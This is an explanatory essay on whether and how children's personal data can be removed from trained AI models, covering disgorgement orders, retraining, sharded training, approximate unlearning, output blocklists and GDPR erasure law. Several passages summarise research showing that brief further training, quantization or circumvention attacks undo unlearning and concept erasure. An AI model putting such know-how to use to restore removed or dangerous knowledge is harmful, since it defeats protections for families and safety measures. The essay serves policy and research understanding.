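A diet app's prediction model serves one purpose and relies mainly on one source of data. If a regulator orders the company to destroy it, the company can train another on lawfully obtained records, and hardly anyone else will be affected. Alipay's model used the records of some 40 million people, but it was also a single-purpose tool built on an unlawful transfer, so destroying it was proportionate to the violation.

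The same order would be drastic for a chatbot or an image generator. If the FTC proved that a developer had unlawfully trained a general model on one child's voice recordings, the developer would have to delete the entire model, because the order covers models built "in whole or in part" from such data. Everything the model had learned from billions of lawful items would be lost, and hospitals, schools and other companies would lose the products they had built on it. If the developer had released the model's weights for download, the order could not force the deletion of copies that other people had already made.

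A judge would probably look for a milder remedy than algorithmic disgorgement, and companies know this. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* concludes that disgorgement is often inappropriate, partly because regulators and litigants have extended it from models built with unlawfully collected data to models that cause harm in use.

Sparing large models from destruction rewards companies for mixing children's data with other data. A developer that trains a small model on 5,000 children's recordings risks having to destroy it, while one that adds the same recordings to a much larger collection may be able to keep its model. A regulator could reduce this advantage by ordering the company to leave the recordings out of its next model and retire the current one by a fixed date. In principle, a developer could also remove a recording from a model without destroying the model.

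### Full retraining

The simplest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the child's data. The developer deletes the data and every copy it can find, resets the parameters to random values and repeats the whole training process.

Retraining the model from scratch without the child's data gives the strongest guarantee, since the new model has never processed that data. The guarantee does not cover copies the developer missed. If a child's birthday picture was posted on two sites and the developer deleted only one copy from the training data, the new model would still be trained on the picture.

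The cost of retraining a model without a child's data depends on the model. A company could retrain a small age estimator in an afternoon, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. No developer will spend that much to remove one photograph, or spend it again each time another family asks.

### Training on separate shards

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which makes retraining take less computation. The developer has to adopt it before training the model, because it changes how training works.

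Suppose a developer randomly divides CC3M, the collection of about 2.27 million captioned pictures used in the filtering tests, into 20 shards of about 113,000 pictures and trains a separate model on each. The system then combines the answers from all 20 models, for instance by majority vote.

Nora's photograph is in one shard, so it has influenced only one of the models. If her mother asks for its removal, the developer deletes the picture and retrains that model on its 5 per cent of the data. The developer can reduce the retraining further by dividing each shard into slices, training on them in order, and storing a copy of the model after each one. If Nora's picture was in the last of ten slices, training can restart from the copy made after the ninth.

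The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A randomly placed deletion has a 19/20 chance of missing any particular shard, so the chance that 20 deletions all miss it is (19/20)^20, or about 36 per cent. On average, 20 deletions therefore require retraining about 64 per cent of the shards, or 13 of the 20.

| Deletions, scattered at random | Retraining if the developer handles each one separately | Retraining if it handles them all together |
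|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of a full training run | 5% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 100 | 500% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 1,500% | practically 100% |

Handling requests in batches keeps retraining from exceeding one full training run, but families have to wait for the next batch. The filter that Creţu and colleagues ran on CC3M missed at least 9,800 pictures of children. A developer that later found and deleted all of them would have to retrain every shard.

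With 1,000 shards, 20 deletions would affect only about 2 per cent of them, but each model would learn from fewer than 2,300 pictures and would probably perform poorly. A company that knows its users' ages could do better by putting all the data from under-18 accounts into two of its 20 shards. It would then never have to retrain more than 10 per cent of its models, however many teenagers asked for deletion. A company that scrapes the web can't easily do this, because it would first have to identify the children in its data.

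In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA made deletion 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set of pictures, it was only 1.36 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

SISA gives essentially the same guarantee as full retraining. Like full retraining, it can miss copies of the child's data, which may be in other shards. It works well for a system that picks a label, such as an age estimator, but poorly for one that generates text or images. With 20 shards, 20 models would have to combine their results at every step of writing a sentence or drawing a picture, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the data.

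### Adjusting the parameters

Approximate unlearning changes a finished model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In ordinary training, each adjustment makes the model slightly more likely to produce the training example. One common unlearning method reverses this for the data to be forgotten. The developer usually trains on other data at the same time, because the model may otherwise lose unrelated abilities. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about the data to be forgotten.

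This approach is appealing because it can take minutes or hours instead of months, but its guarantee is much weaker. Researchers often define success by comparing the adjusted model with one retrained without the data. For any behaviour, such as correctly completing the caption "Nora's fifth birthday at", the adjusted model's probability of showing it must be at most e^ε times the retrained model's, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, neither probability can be more than about 1.1 times the other.

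Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for some simple models. For large neural networks they generally can't, so developers have to rely on tests.

### What the tests found

Testing whether a model has forgotten data requires facts it could have learned only from that data. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each one's life. They fine-tuned language models on all 200, tried to make the models forget between 2 and 20, and compared the results with models that had never learned about those authors. The task resembles a family's request to remove one person's data. None of the methods they tried closely matched the comparison models.

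*MUSE*, which Shi and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced, to varying degrees, how much of the text a model could repeat. But all except one left the model noticeably different from one that had never seen the text, so an outsider could infer what the developer had tried to remove. The methods also tended to make models worse at other tasks, and they worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they would for a company receiving deletion requests from families every week.

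Compressing a model can also restore information that unlearning seemed to have removed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) examines unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget after unlearning, and 83 per cent after compression, which companies routinely use to make models cheaper to run. A company could therefore pass its own test, then unintentionally restore most of what it had removed when it compressed the model for release.

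*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) tested whether unlearning could remove dangerous scientific knowledge, and found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo the effects of leading methods. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so approximate unlearning offers a family little protection once a developer has published the weights.

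Leaving material out from the start worked much better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pre-training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand.

These experiments used relatively small language models, and newer methods may do better. Dangerous biology is also a broad subject that a model learns from many documents, whereas Nora's seizures may be mentioned only once in the training data, and the model may have learned almost nothing about them. A fact like that could be easier to remove. The results above are more relevant to families whose children's details appear many times, as after a widely reported accident, and those families have the most reason to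 worry.

Pham and colleagues (2023) examined several methods for erasing a subject or an artist's style from an image generator and found that none removed it completely (*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*).

### OpenAI's blocklist

OpenAI does not offer families any of these methods. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the provincial regulators that untraining a language model so that it no longer used or generated a particular person's information was "not currently feasible". It said that training repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters and that its models do not store copies of their training data. The claim about copies is true in the sense that a model contains no separate file about a particular child, but researchers have extracted near-copies of training images from some image generators.

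When OpenAI accepts a deletion request, it adds the person's details to a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from including them in its answers, and filters them out of future training runs.

An output block is quick to set up and needs no retraining, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the company has to apply it to every answer for as long as the model is in use. It can miss a nickname or a misspelling, and it can block answers about the wrong people. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", which many men share, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A company that uses a block must also keep a list of the details that families want removed. The block works only on a model that the company runs, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the block.

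OpenAI has refined the system for public figures so that it can block one detail, such as a home address, without blocking everything about the person. This helps a private child little, since nobody has a legitimate need for ChatGPT to discuss her.

Filtering future training data is the more valuable half of the arrangement. Canada's federal office counted OpenAI's retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as effectively ending the company's overbroad use of personal information in those models. If a company replaces its models every year or two and leaves Nora's details out of each new one, she gets the equivalent of full retraining after a delay. This works only if the company trains each new model from scratch rather than building on the old one, and if the filter detects her details in whatever new pages the crawler has copied.

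### Does unlearning count as erasure?

The GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data wherever a company holds it. Unlearning changes only the model, so it can't fully satisfy that right. Even if a developer removed every trace of a child's photograph from its model, the picture would still be in its training set, its backups and perhaps a folder of test images.

Whether it satisfies the duty for the model is less clear. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) argues that people confuse removing information from a model with preventing the model from producing it. A developer can retrain without the forum post about Nora's seizures, and the model may still say that she has epilepsy because it learned this from another page or guessed it from the context. If the developer instead blocks every such answer, the information can remain in the parameters. If it returns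 when someone compresses the model, a lawyer for the family could fairly argue that it was never erased.

Developers can reply that a language model does not store personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued this in a 2024 discussion paper, concluding that the right to erasure applies to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* has since left it to developers to show that a model is anonymous, so the argument now needs evidence about the particular model.

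The better reply is that the remedy should be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from searches for a man's name, while the newspaper page stayed online. That remedy suppressed an output, and it dealt with most of the harm. A block that stops a chatbot from discussing Nora's health does something similar. Spending $100 million to remove one forum post would be absurd. Guidance from France's regulator, the CNIL, takes roughly this view and allows output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. Canada's federal office also accepted OpenAI's commitments without making it untrain a model.

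This reply is convincing when the data is one ordinary fact in a model that the developer runs on its own servers, if the developer also deletes its stored copies and leaves the fact out of the next model. It is weak when anyone can download the model. It is also weaker when the model is small, because retraining might cost a few hundred dollars, and when the developer ignored an objection before training began and then argued that undoing the training would be too expensive.

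### A photograph without a caption

All these remedies require someone to find the child's data first. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it acts on a request only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. An email address or telephone number beside the text can establish this. If the person has a common name and nothing else connects her to the text, OpenAI will tell her only whether the name appears in its training data. The regulators found that the company was not doing enough to give people access to their information, though they recognised the technical difficulty.

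Their inquiry covered only text models. The same standard would be much harder on children if it were applied to pictures. Suppose the blog's photograph of Nora had no caption and its file name was "IMG_2043", and her mother asked the developer of an image generator to remove it. A search for "Nora" would find nothing. A search for the blog's address would find the picture if the developer had kept the address and her mother still remembered it, but it would not find copies from other sites.

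Her mother could send the original photograph, and software could search for matching files. This is probably her best chance, and it works well for exact copies and reasonably well for resized ones. But her mother may no longer have the original, and a preschool or photographer may have taken a picture the family has never seen.

The remaining option is to search by face. The family would have to give the developer a clear picture of Nora, and the developer would have to compute a template of her face and compare it with every other face in the collection. If Nora is now 14, the software would have to recognise her at five. Even a program that wrongly matched only one face in a million would return about 1,000 pictures of other people from a collection of a billion faces, and many of those people would presumably be children. Somebody would have to look through the pictures, and the developer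 could not show them to Nora's mother without exposing those children.

The GDPR does not require the developer to go this far. Under Article 11, a company that can show it cannot identify someone in its data does not have to carry out her erasure request unless she provides additional information that makes identification possible. Nora's family therefore has to give the company more of her personal data to have any chance of getting the data it already holds removed.

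The family can't get round this by testing the model either. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that methods for telling whether a model had trained on a particular text mostly did little better than guessing. If the developer keeps its dataset private, Nora's mother may be unable to show that it ever contained the photograph.
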